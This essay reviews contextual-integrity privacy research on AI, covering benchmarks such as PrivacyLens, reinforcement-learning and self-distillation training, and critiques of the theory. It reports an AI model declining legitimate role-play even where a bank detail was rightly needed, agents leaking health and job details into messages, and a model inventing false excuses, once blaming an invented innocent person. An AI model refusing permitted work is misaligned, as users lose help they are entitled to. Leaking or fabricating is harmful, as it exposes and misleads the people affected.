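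A model's average also hides disagreement that a developer needs to know about. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* found that its models matched the general view well but couldn't capture every annotator's perspective. One response is to give the model a persona, which is a description of a particular person. The title of *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) names this approach. However, somebody would still have to ask a bipolar patient to find out whether a model given that patient's persona answers as the patient would.

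Models can also stand in for people in conversation. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play two characters, one who holds private information and one who wants it. The researchers varied the situation, the holder's disposition, how the holder made decisions, and the underlying model. The holders shared information with people who needed it and were entitled to it, but also with people who weren't entitled to it.

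Such a simulation lets researchers repeat a conversation under many conditions, which would be slow and sometimes unethical with real secrets. It can suggest, for instance, that people are more likely to reveal a secret under persistent questioning. But if a simulated patient confides in an insurer, researchers still don't know whether real patients would do so or would think it right. Simulations are best used to produce hypotheses that can be tested in studies of people.

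### Training is missing from the tests

None of these instruments addresses whether it is appropriate to train a model on someone's data. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* explicitly shifts its focus from training data to what a model reveals while it is running. CI-Bench tests assistants that share a user's details, GoldCoin's norms govern disclosures of medical information, and the information flows in LLM-CI start from smart devices. "Training data" in the title of Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's 2024 paper refers to the source of a model's attitudes. Tamber and colleagues compare PrivacyAlign with eight other benchmarks, and all nine test what a model or agent discloses.

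A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence of how well a model judges the use of people's data for training. People have long experience of secretaries, doctors and friends who keep or betray confidences, and models' training data includes a great deal of writing about it. The data includes much less about how patients feel when a company trains a chatbot on their posts, and some of that writing comes from AI companies and their critics.

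Neutral wording is also harder to find for AI training. "An AI company learns from public discussions of health" and "an AI company scrapes patients' posts" could both describe what happened to the lithium post, but few readers would rate them the same. LLM-CI's remedy works when every phrasing describes the flow in the same way. Here, the majority answer could depend on how many of the 33 prompts contained the word "scrapes".

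The developer has a conflict of interest as well. If it asks its own chatbot whether the training was fair, it is consulting a product that it tuned and that exists because of that training. Asking several companies' models would help a little, but the models could all share the same bias.

Tran and colleagues' vignettes could fill part of the gap, because they include "training future AI models" as one of eight purposes. A researcher could give a model the same vignettes and compare its ratings with people's, in average level as well as correlation. The result might be hard to interpret. Participants did not detectably distinguish between a hospital and an insurance company, but a model trained on writing about privacy might rate them differently. Its ratings would then differ from the survey's, but they might be closer to what people would say if they read each vignette carefully.

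Only asking people more questions could settle that, and a model could help choose the questions. The researcher could have several models rate thousands of training scenarios, then ask forum members, patients or fan writers about the ones on which the models disagree or change their answers with the wording. The researcher should also include some scenarios on which the models agree, because all the models might be 20 points too lenient.

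## Can AI systems follow these norms when they handle personal data?

An AI model that sensibly judges when sharing information is appropriate may still leak a secret when it writes an email. The risk grows as people let AI agents read their messages, files and calendars and act for them. In each task, an agent can take information from these sources and share it with someone who was never meant to have it.

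### A health detail in a message to an employer

Suppose the woman who posted about lithium also uses an AI assistant with a memory feature, which saves notes from her conversations and gives them to the model later. In March she asks whether lithium could be making her hands shake. In May she tells the assistant to ask her manager for Thursday afternoon off. The assistant finds a hospital appointment in her calendar and the note about lithium in its memory, and writes, "I need to leave at two on Thursday for a blood test to check my lithium level."

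| Parameter | March: asking for advice | May: asking for time off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | The woman | The assistant, on her behalf |
| Recipient | The company that runs the assistant | Her manager |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Information type | A drug and a symptom | A drug, and by implication her diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In exchange for health advice | Because it was relevant to the appointment |
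| Verdict under familiar norms | Appropriate, if the company uses it only to answer her | Breach |

The manager needs to know when she will be away, but not what illness she has. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case in *Beyond Disclosure*. They point out that the company may have collected the information lawfully, since the user volunteered it and may even have switched the memory on. The problem is that the information later moves from one context to another. They also distinguish memory features from memorisation. A user can usually find and delete a saved note, but nobody can do that with a fact stored in a model's weights.

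If the woman reads the draft before it is sent, she can remove the sentence. She loses that chance if an agent sends messages by itself. A blanket ban on using health notes at work would go too far, because she might one day want to mention the tremor when asking for different duties.

### Correct answers, wrong actions

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, tested whether models that recognise a bad flow also avoid creating one. They drew 493 cases from American privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowdworkers, and developed each case in four steps:

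1. They described a flow that breaks a norm, using all five parameters. In one, John's manager learns that John is talking to other companies about a new job.
2. GPT-4 turned the description into a short story, leaving out words such as "confidential" that would give away the answer.
3. A simulated agent with email, a calendar and other tools worked on a related task, such as writing to John's manager. The researchers kept the record of its work but deleted the final action.
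4. The model under test read the record, which might include a lunch with a recruiter, and supplied the missing action.

The researchers also asked each model directly whether the flow was acceptable. GPT-4 did well on these questions, but it leaked information in 26% of its actions, even with a prompt telling it to protect privacy. Llama 3 70B leaked in 39%.

The correct answer to every direct question was "no", so a model that always said no would have scored 100%. Some of the gap may therefore reflect caution in answering questions rather than an understanding that models failed to apply. Shao and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult cases, so these percentages don't estimate how often assistants leak in everyday use. On the other hand, a fixed record may make the test too easy. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports substantially higher risks when researchers turned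 such tests into live interactions between agents.

Agents may also lack the facts they need to judge whether an information flow is appropriate. Telling John's manager about his job search would be acceptable if John had already mentioned it in a meeting the manager attended. Yi (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, used models' explanations of their decisions to find such ambiguities. Resolving them improved the decisions by up to 22.3% on one measure of accuracy.

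### Rewarding a model for what it shares and what it withholds

Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program scores a model's outputs and then adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used it to teach appropriate disclosure. The lead researcher's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026), sets out the method:

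1. GPT-4 invented 729 tasks, such as sending an email on someone's behalf, and supplied personal details for each. It labelled every detail as required or restricted, guided by a principle of confidentiality, proportionality or consent.
2. The model in training received the details mixed together, without the labels. It reasoned about which ones were appropriate to share and then wrote the message.
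3. A program searched the message for keywords from each group and calculated a reward.
4. The training algorithm compared several answers to the same task and made the better ones more likely.

The reward is

R = (required keywords present / all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present / all restricted keywords),

or −1 if the answer doesn't follow the prescribed format. Suppose a request for a medical appointment has three required keywords and two restricted ones.

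| Message | Calculation | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Includes only the three required keywords | 3/3 − 0/2 | 1 |
| Includes two required keywords and nothing restricted | 2/3 − 0/2 | 0.67 |
| Includes all five | 3/3 − 2/2 | 0 |
| Includes none | 0/3 − 0/2 | 0 |

Saying nothing earns no higher a reward than telling the recipient everything, so the model can't do well by refusing to help. But the program can miss a paraphrase, such as a message that reveals cancer by mentioning "my regular visits to the oncologist." The labels also came from GPT-4, so the model learned norms that may differ from people's. Lan calls the keyword reward coarse and wants future work to use human annotations.

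Training helped every model in the study. After training, Mistral 7B withheld all the restricted information in 89% of the test tasks, up from 39%, and included everything required in 83%, up from 67%. The largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, improved from 52% to 78% at withholding restricted information but fell from 67% to 64% at including what the task required. It got both right in only half of the tasks.

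The training also improved results on PrivacyLens. Among Mistral's helpful answers, the share with a leak fell from 52% to 30%, and its helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 3. Without the training, a prompt to reason about contextual integrity reduced that share only to 47%, and helpfulness dropped to 1.17. The same prompt reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall leakage from 29% to 20%, but its helpfulness fell from 2.75 to 2.31.

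### One model with two teachers

A single reward tells the model little about what it did wrong. A score of 0.5 could mean that it left out something necessary or that it revealed something it should have withheld. *It Takes Two* (2026), from May, proposes self-distillation instead, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. It uses the same synthetic tasks and labels:

1. The model explains each label, giving a reason why the task needs one detail or why the recipient shouldn't get another.
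2. The researchers create two teachers from the model. One receives the reasons for sharing, and the other receives the reasons for withholding.
3. The student, which is the model without these explanations, writes a message. At each word, both teachers calculate how likely they would be to choose each possible next word.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of both teachers.

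In symbols, training minimises

λ × D(student, sharing teacher) + (1 − λ) × D(student, withholding teacher),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The researchers normally set λ to 0.5, which gives the teachers equal weight. The ideal student then multiplies the teachers' two probabilities for each word, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

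In this invented example, the message to the manager has reached "I need Thursday afternoon off for". Each phrase counts as one step.

| Next phrase | Sharing teacher | Withholding teacher | Ideal student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| an appointment | 60% | 55% | 73% |
| a lithium test | 35% | 1% | 8% |
| personal reasons | 5% | 44% | 19% |

A simple average would have given the lithium test 18%. Multiplying the teachers' probabilities gives a low score to any phrase that is unlikely under either teacher, so the student gives a higher probability to the phrase that is reasonably likely under both.

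*It Takes Two* compares this method with reinforcement learning on seven models. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Measure | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld everything restricted | 35% | 74% | 84% |
| Included everything required | 68% | 61% | 62% |
| Did both | 23% | 43% | 53% |
| Leaked on PrivacyLens | 47% | 40% | 36% |
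| Helpfulness on PrivacyLens (0–3) | 2.45 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

Self-distillation made some models less useful, so the paper's description of the PrivacyLens result as privacy without a loss of usefulness is too generous as a general claim. On the synthetic tasks, four of the seven models included all the required information less often than before training, and one fell from 68% to 59%. On PrivacyLens, three became slightly less helpful. Self-distillation still achieved both privacy and usefulness more often than reinforcement learning on all seven models, and it needed about half the computing time per training step.

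### Ordinary fine-tuning can undo good behaviour

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, January 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless-looking examples can make a model much worse at handling private information.

Researchers generated 3,000 office tasks, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant used any emails and files that seemed relevant. In the other, it asked the user before looking at them. Neither set of answers contained a privacy violation. Models trained on the first set lost an average of 70% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens questions, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98%. (A 70% loss would take a model from 90 correct answers to 27.) Models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5%.

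Real datasets had smaller effects. GPT-4o-mini lost 24% of its accuracy after training on empathetic conversations, 17% after customer support, and 20% after code that printed its internal variables. Training on school mathematics problems caused almost no loss. After training on the conversations and customer support, models' scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2%, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the loss of accuracy.

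Training on one group's personal data can apparently make a model more likely to mishandle another group's in deployment. In one of these experiments, Goel and colleagues added irrelevant demographic details about users to the empathetic training conversations, and GPT-4o-mini's loss grew from 24% to 33%, although no example misused the details.

Removing the most damaging tenth of the conversations reduced the loss from 24% to 15%. Mixing equal amounts of the two office datasets reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from 98% to 65%. All six models in the study are now old. Newer ones may be more robust, but a company would have to test for privacy after each round of fine-tuning to find out.

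### A real need and the wrong recipient

Ebead and colleagues' November 2026 simulations had one character seek another's private information, and varied whether the information was needed and whether the character asking was entitled to it. In an online marketplace, for example, another shopper is not entitled to a buyer's address, but the delivery team needs it after a purchase.

Characters played by Gemini 2.5 Flash always withheld information when there was no need to share it and the person asking had no relevant role. They always shared it with the rightful recipient. They had more trouble when the need was real but the wrong person asked. In one case, a college's billing office needed the bank details of a student who was waiting for a refund, but she gave them to a fellow student who asked for them. Characters played by all four models in the comparison made this kind of mistake.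 The models in CI-Bench had also struggled with recipients.

These models were playing people with invented life stories, so the simulations are only indirect evidence about assistants. An assistant instructed to protect its user might be more careful. The simulations do show that refusing more often isn't a solution, because sceptical characters sometimes refused people who were entitled to the information. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to play the characters at all, even when a university employee legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend.

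### Memory, and facts that combine

An assistant has more chances to reveal personal details the longer it works for someone. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from CIMemories, a test of assistants that store personal details. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40. They reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model leaked different details on different runs. Prompts about privacy made models share everything or nothing.

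Self-distillation did much better than reinforcement learning on this test. According to *It Takes Two*, after 48 tasks a small Qwen model had leaked about 26% of the details at least once. Reinforcement learning reduced this to about 21%, and self-distillation reduced it to below 5%.

Part of the problem is how assistants store their notes. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that researchers usually give the model a plain list and leave it to work out what is relevant. KC and colleagues propose that a system also record the context in which the user supplied each fact and restrict that fact's later use accordingly. Labeling the lithium note "health advice" could have kept it out of the email to the manager.

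Labels on single notes work less well when each note is harmless alone but several together reveal something private. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, these facts reveal that the user will attend counselling there on that date. When the user later asks for a packing list, the assistant could mention the counselling even though the list doesn't require it.

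The researchers built 288 fictional cases like this and tested six memory systems, with Qwen3.5 9B writing the answers. They told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. The model still stated the whole secret in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system. A case counted only if it did so in at least two of three attempts.

They then tried several remedies. These are the results for A-Mem, the system with the most disclosures:

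| Remedy | Cases with the secret disclosed | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.9% | 20% |
| Stronger privacy instructions | 13.2% | 20% |
| Masking personal details | 0% | 5% |
| Removing names and codes that link the notes | 5.6% | 19% |
| Supplying only one note | 0% | 13% |
| Checking the answer with a second model | 0% | 28% |

The second model looks like the best remedy, but the researchers told it what each task permitted, and a real assistant would have to work that out itself. Most of the additional tasks it completed also required leaving out unrelated personal information. Removing the links halved disclosure even when the service, place and date all stayed visible, so a filter that looks only for sensitive words would miss much of the risk. The model that Lan and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning disclosed fewer secrets than the untrained version, but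 it still disclosed some and did worse on ordinary tasks.

KC and colleagues describe how such clues could cost someone money. In their hypothetical example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about the diagnosis. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations about the cancer helps fill in the insurance application. It never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital check-ups and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. Each step may be lawful, and neither the chatbot's provider nor the insurer sees the whole sequence of events.

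### Should an assistant invent an excuse?

An assistant that has to protect a detail can leave it out or describe it vaguely. In *Say Something Else* (April 2026), Xiao, Li and colleagues proposed replacing the detail with a plausible but false one. The woman's message could ask for the afternoon off without giving a reason, mention "a health matter", or claim she was attending a training course.

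The researchers compared these strategies in 792 scenarios with seven models. A simulated recipient asked two follow-up questions, and another model tried to guess the hidden details. Follow-up questions raised the share of details guessed exactly by 12 percentage points for vagueness, 8 for omission and 4 for substitution. Xiao and colleagues suggest that evasive replies invite questions that a complete story doesn't.

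Each strategy's overall score was its privacy score multiplied by its usefulness score. Substitution ranked first at 0.76, followed by omission at 0.73, no protection at 0.69 and vagueness at 0.66. But omission leaked less than substitution in all seven models. With GPT-5.4, for example, the leakage score was 0.21 for omission and 0.25 for substitution. Substitution ranked first because its messages were more useful, and the usefulness score didn't account for what happens if the recipient later discovers the truth.

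Xiao and colleagues argue that this isn't deception because the manager still learns everything needed to approve the time off. They compare it to telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of a therapy session. But that statement is true, because therapy is a personal appointment, while the training course doesn't exist. A norm against sharing a diagnosis with a manager doesn't also permit an employee to lie. Saying "I have an appointment" would protect the woman nearly as well, and she wouldn't have to keep up a false story.

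### Whose expectations does an assistant serve?

Xiao and colleagues limit substitution to the user's own details, but an example in their appendix breaks that rule. A user's partner asks about James Peterson, a colleague whom the firm has disciplined for leaking confidential information. The model replies that the partner has mixed up the names and that the culprit was Michael Torres. The reply received full marks for privacy, usefulness and naturalness, even though the model has accused an innocent person if someone called Michael Torres works at the firm.

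An assistant takes its instructions from the user, but much of what it reads, including most of the messages in an inbox, comes from other people. Many tests leave these people out. In Ebead and colleagues' simulations, the person holding the information was always its subject. Xiao and colleagues rewrote PrivacyLens cases in which the sensitive information concerned someone other than the sender.

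Suppose the woman asks her assistant to tell an aunt why her own sister missed a wedding, and the sister's messages mention her bipolar disorder. If the woman hasn't asked the assistant to include the diagnosis, it should leave it out. If she has, the choice is harder, because her sister told her in confidence and the woman's permission doesn't settle the matter. But the aunt may already know, or the sister may have asked the woman to explain, and the assistant may be unaware of either. It could ask the woman whether her sister would mind and then follow the woman's decision, as a tactful secretary might. This protects the sister only as far as the woman is willing to protect her, which is also true of confidences between relatives when no AI is involved.

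The sister has a separate complaint against the company that runs the assistant. When the assistant reads her messages, they reach the company's servers, even if the assistant never repeats them. The woman agreed to this, but her sister didn't. The company could more easily justify processing the messages only to answer the woman and then deleting them than keeping them to train its next model.

### Why a discreet assistant doesn't make its training fair

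KC and colleagues argue that memorisation needs its own legal justification even if the model never discloses what it has stored. Contextual integrity also supports judging training and deployment separately, because they involve different flows of information and often different people. An assistant that keeps the woman's diagnosis from her manager protects her as a user, but that doesn't justify copying other forum members' posts for training, when those members may never use the assistant.

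Discretion counts in the developer's favour, as differential privacy does, but it doesn't justify taking the posts.

A developer might also argue that it needs real conversations to teach a model discretion. Both training methods weaken that argument, since they achieved their gains with fewer than 750 invented tasks. But the models had already learned language and social conventions from vast collections of text, and some of their discretion may come from the kind of writing whose use contributors dispute. The developer can weigh that benefit against the contributors' objections, but it isn't evidence that the contributors accepted the use.

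## What if the norms are missing, disputed or shaped by companies?

The verdicts on the lithium post, the sleep recordings and the message to the manager all depended on an analyst being able to find the relevant norm. Few scholars question whether this is possible. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, reports finding 151 legal publications since 2019 that mention the theory, only ten of which criticised it and chose another. But the critics identify real problems for a developer who wants to rely on norms. The norms may not exist yet, analysts may describe them in incompatible ways, and companies can change them.

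### Technology that unsettles the norms used to judge it

Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, argues in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025) that contextual integrity can't assess a technology that transforms the practices from which the theory draws its norms. Prégent doesn't object to using the theory in simpler cases. If a library moves its paper lending records to a standalone computer, the context is the same, so the old norms still apply. The same is true of an AI assistant for doctors, because health care already had informational norms.

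A problem arises when a new practice has no norms and the analyst borrows some from elsewhere. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum compared searching the web with searching a library catalogue, and argued that search companies should be as discreet as librarians. Prégent replies that, on Nissenbaum's own account, norms have authority because a particular context developed them for its own purposes, so librarians' norms have no automatic authority over a search engine. Someone could equally have compared the web with newspapers, television news or the Yellow Pages. Those contexts favour open access, and under their norms tracking searches might not have looked like a breach.

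Socially disruptive technologies weaken old norms before new ones have formed. Prégent's examples include civil aviation, the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web. In Prégent's view, normative evaluation can't solve this problem, because an analyst evaluates a flow only after finding that it breaks a norm, and a badly chosen comparison can hide the breach. Even if the analyst does evaluate the flow, the values used to judge it may be changing too. Prégent concludes that contextual integrity can judge these technologies only in retrospect, which would be too late for a developer deciding what to train on.

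Prégent acknowledges a gap in the argument, which is that there is no clear threshold for calling a technology disruptive. A technology can also disrupt some norms and not others. For example, the web transformed publishing, but a physician still shouldn't sell a patient's diagnosis to a marketing company.

The objection applies less to scraped data than it first appears to. The bipolar support forum had norms before anyone scraped it, and an analyst does not need to know the norms of AI training to see that training takes the posts outside the group. Prégent's own remedy supports this, because it would require analysts to compare the old and new practices within a single context. The uncertainty arises when the analyst then asks what would justify taking the posts, because nobody has much experience of weighing a chatbot's benefits against the candour of a forum's members.

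Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that it is sometimes impossible to find an established norm for comparison. She argued that other theories of privacy do no better in such cases. That may be true, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether a use of data is acceptable.

### Is a chat a search, a diary or a consultation?

Mussgnug thinks that people are too quick to declare the norms missing. AI ethics often treats AI as a new field that needs its own principles, and one review found about 200 guidelines proposing them. Mussgnug points out that this approach suits developers, who can ignore the rules of the fields they enter, and ethicists, who can advise on fields in which they have no expertise. The alternative is to treat an AI system as a new part of an existing field, such as medicine, education or journalism. The system would then have to follow that field's norms unless its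 developer could justify departing from them.

Mental health chatbots are Mussgnug's best example. Their makers promise support comparable to therapy, but have shared users' disclosures widely, including for targeted marketing. Anyone who offers something like therapy takes on a therapist's duty of confidentiality, so the sharing violates an existing norm. Mussgnug extends the argument to general-purpose models. People follow different norms at work, at church and in friends' homes, and a model used in all these settings should do the same. Its developer could make it adapt to each context, build separate versions, or forbid some uses.

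Adapting the rules to the context could create a new problem. In *The 7th PrivaCI report*, Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider (2025) summarise a paper by Armen Khatchatourov, who warns that software generally infers the context and switches rules without the user's knowledge or participation. A company whose software classifies a conversation as a chat or a consultation has taken over a decision that people normally make together.

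Conversations with a general chatbot show how far borrowed norms can go.

| Comparison | Norm it suggests | Implication for training | Where the comparison fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | The company may use queries to improve the service | Arguably acceptable | People rarely tell a search engine a long personal story |
| Diary | Nobody else reads it | Breach | A diary doesn't answer, and its owner doesn't send it to a company |
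| Consultation | The adviser keeps confidences and uses them to help the client | Requires permission | A general chatbot doesn't have a doctor's or lawyer's professional duties |

Sending the conversation to the user's employer would be unacceptable under any of these comparisons, so an analyst can be confident about that flow without choosing between them. The verdict on training does depend on the comparison, and even the comparison with a consultation leaves it open to argument. A developer could say that its model learns from each user to serve the next one better, as doctors do with patients. But a doctor applies those lessons under a duty of confidentiality, while a model may repeat a user's words to a stranger.

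Mussgnug's approach works well when a company markets its chatbot as a therapist, because the company has invited the comparison. It works less well when someone mentions feeling depressed while asking a general chatbot for a recipe. The topic of a conversation can't determine which norms apply. Doctors must keep medical information confidential because of their role, and a friend who hears about a rash doesn't take on a doctor's duties.

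*Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, which uses the theory, makes a similar concession when it describes the norms for digital personal assistants as "only just emerging". Prégent is therefore partly right about chatbots. A developer can find norms against many ways of disclosing a chat, but no settled norm on training on chats. The developer still has to defend the training directly, by its effects on users and on their reasons for confiding in the chatbot, because the lack of a norm doesn't amount to permission.

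### One context, several descriptions

Even where norms exist, people may disagree about what they are. The sociologist James Rule made this criticism several years before Prégent and Diamantis. His *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019) argued that privacy norms are volatile and disputed, and that analysts tend to choose the interpretation that suits the values they already hold. He thought this flexibility explained the theory's appeal to policymakers who wanted to calm disputes over new uses of data. The Obama White House's "Respect for Context" principle, which both campaigners and technology companies welcomed, is consistent with his explanation.

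Prégent gives two examples. After the September 2001 attacks, the USA Patriot Act let the government obtain library borrowing records, although American librarians' professional code required strict confidentiality. Nissenbaum treated the code as the library's norm, but someone more worried about security could have chosen the Act. The purposes of a context can be disputed in the same way. Nissenbaum says that American health care exists to cure illness and relieve suffering. A critic could look at how the system operates and say that its aims are fast diagnosis and getting drugs to market quickly. By that account, selling clinic records to a drug company looks much more like serving the purposes of health care.

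Diamantis imagines such a dispute reaching a neutral judge who sincerely tries to apply contextual integrity. A user's lawyer says people who search with Google are like researchers in a public library. Google's lawyer says they are customers, or perhaps an audience that Google offers to advertisers. Website owners and advertisers also take part in each search and might describe it differently again. Diamantis thinks all these descriptions may be accurate in a sense, and the theory doesn't let any one party decide between them.

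The library comparison can also weaken the case for privacy. To get a library card for a son, Diamantis had to hand over a driver's licence, and giving a false one would have been a felony. If Google is like a library, it could apparently demand everyone's name, photograph, address and eye colour before letting them search. People who searched anonymously might even be violating Google's privacy.

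A judge could answer this particular argument. Libraries identify borrowers partly to get their books back, and that purpose doesn't apply to a search engine, which lends nothing. Analysts applying contextual integrity are meant to consider such purposes. But someone has to make that reply in court, which supports Diamantis's wider point that complicated standards favour whoever can afford better lawyers and experts. Companies also build the platforms, so they have more influence than users over how a context looks before any dispute begins. A judge who wants written evidence of what both sides expected may turn to the privacy policy, which would bring back notice and choice.

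The second stage gives the judge little more certainty. Nissenbaum lists autonomy, democracy, security, efficiency and the pursuit of wealth among the relevant values, but doesn't rank them. Diamantis concludes that the theory may have no clear-cut violations. Under a theory based on consent, by contrast, a company that never disclosed a practice has clearly broken the rule. Precedent wouldn't help much either, because a ruling about libraries would offer little guidance on clinics.

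These criticisms are strong for close cases but exaggerated for easy ones. Suppose a crisis helpline sold named transcripts to an insurer. Nearly every value on the list would count against the sale, as would the helpline's purpose. A longer list of values makes a decision harder only if the values conflict. The values do conflict over the lithium post, because a chatbot trained on it might help other patients.

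There is also some evidence that people can agree about privacy. Martin and Nissenbaum's respondents largely agreed about what violates it, and people who looked for leaks in AI agents' messages agreed more often than chance would predict. But Xiao and colleagues cite research showing that people often disagree about privacy violations because of their experiences and preferences. All this evidence concerns ordinary people's reactions to particular cases, so it doesn't show that lawyers paid to argue opposing sides would agree.

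Existing legal tests, such as the European balancing test for AI training, have the same weakness. Meta won under that test in Cologne, as Diamantis might have predicted, but one ruling in urgent proceedings can't establish a pattern.

### How a breach becomes the norm

Suppose an analyst has identified a norm correctly and everyone accepts the description. The norm can still change, and a company can help to change it. If the company suddenly does something unacceptable, people notice and protest. Diamantis argues that it can reach the same point safely through small steps, because people get used to each one before the next begins. An invented chatbot company might proceed as follows:

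1. It stores conversations so that users can reread them.
2. Its staff read some conversations to check quality.
3. It trains its model on conversations that users have rated.
4. It trains on all conversations unless the user opts out.
5. It removes the opt-out.

The total change from the first step to the last is large. But an analyst who takes current practice as the norm would compare the last step only with the one before it, and see a company removing a setting that few people used. Nissenbaum recognised this danger in her 2010 book, writing in a passage quoted by Diamantis that her framework seems to provide "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". She hoped that contexts would be robust enough to prevent such shifts.

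Courts could make the problem worse through what Diamantis calls a one-way ratchet, even if they wrongly forbade practices as often as they wrongly allowed them. If a judge wrongly forbids a practice, the company can alter it slightly and try again, but the people affected by a wrongly allowed practice have no similar way to reopen the question, and in time everyone gets used to the practice.

A company could get an intrusive practice approved by trying enough variations of it. Suppose judges correctly reject such a practice 95% of the time, and the company tries 20 variations in separate cases. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one variation gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real cases wouldn't be independent, because judges read one another's decisions, and a company might give up after several expensive defeats. But the company still has an advantage as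 long as it can try again after losing and its users can't reverse their losses.

However, company practices and public approval don't always change together. Training on consumers' chats had apparently become the default at the large American chatbot companies by late 2025, yet ChatGPT users surveyed that year still leaned against other organisations using their chats. In another survey, people who felt resigned weren't more lenient. The ratchet therefore affects predictive expectations more directly than normative ones, so an analyst who asks what people think ought to happen has some protection against it. That protection may not last, since people who grow up with a practice may see nothing wrong with it.

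### Context gaming and data minimisation

At the 2026 symposium that PrivaCI reports, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University described "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes what users expect, or exploits the cues they rely on, to make a questionable data flow seem acceptable. One method is the dark pattern, an interface designed to steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

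A chatbot gives a company many opportunities to choose the norms that suit it. The company could give the chatbot a warm voice and a human name, so that users confide in it as they would in a friend, and then tell a regulator that they were using a software tool. It would collect what people said under the norms of friendship and use it under the norms of software. An analyst can resist this by asking how the company presented the service to its users and judging its use of their data by that description.

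Apthorpe proposes combining contextual integrity with data minimisation, the principle in European law that personal data should be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Contextual integrity tests whether a flow fits the norms, and minimisation tests whether the organisation needs the data. Apthorpe illustrated how the two can diverge with Discord's age checks and Meta's AI-driven personalisation of advertisements. These invented cases show how each test can catch something that the other misses:

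| Use of data | Does it fit the norms? | Is the data necessary for the stated purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot rereads a user's last message before answering the next | Yes | Yes |
| A medical chatbot asks for a full psychiatric history before advising on a sprained ankle | Perhaps, since doctors ask about patients' histories | No |
| An employer's software reads a support forum to learn how people write when they stop taking lithium | No | Yes |
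| A chatbot company gives an advertiser whole conversations, though the advertiser needs only a count of users | No | No |

The second row shows how minimisation can limit context gaming. A professional manner may make the question about psychiatric history seem normal, but the answer is still irrelevant to an ankle problem. Minimisation also gives some protection against the ratchet, because even if everyone came to expect companies to keep chats indefinitely, a regulator could still ask why a company needed a five-year-old conversation about a recipe.

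As Apthorpe recognises, an organisation can weaken minimisation by defining its purpose broadly or exaggerating what it needs. This is a particular problem for training, because a developer that wants to build the best possible general chatbot can say that almost any text would help. The Cologne court accepted that Meta's training was necessary. Pairing the two tests is therefore likely to limit the storage and use of chats more than the collection of training data. Minimisation would be more demanding if the purpose were narrower, such as teaching a chatbot the side effects of lithium.

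Researchers who use contextual integrity are wary of confusing it with minimisation. Sharing even the minimum can be wrong if it goes to the wrong recipient, and a patient may want a specialist to know more than the minimum. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu list minimisation among the traditional approaches that fail to protect people adequately, and PrivaCI's *CI Washing Bingo*, a chart of common misuses of the theory, has a square for treating the two as the same. Apthorpe's proposal avoids that mistake by keeping the tests separate.

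### Repairing the theory

Defenders can reply that contextual integrity does not simply approve whatever is customary. Normative evaluation can condemn a practice that everyone expects if it harms people or undermines the purposes of its context. This is a good reply as long as the evaluation takes place. As Prégent points out, if evaluation begins only when someone finds a breach of existing norms, a practice that has become normal may never be evaluated.

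One solution is to evaluate important practices even when they break no current norm. Nissenbaum already allows analysts to go straight to the evaluation when a practice is too new to have a predecessor, and they could do the same when they suspect that a company has engineered the norm. Analysts could also judge a practice by the norms that applied when people supplied their data, much as people's expectations at the time of collection matter under European law. This would protect old data, but data posted today would still be judged by today's norms, which companies may already have shaped.

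A stronger fix would forbid some practices whatever people come to expect. Diamantis suggests facial recognition in public places as a candidate. Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin propose a more systematic version, summarised by Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider. It draws on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. A flow of information would be unjust if it pushed anyone below a minimum level in any of ten core capabilities, such as bodily health, emotions or affiliation with other people.

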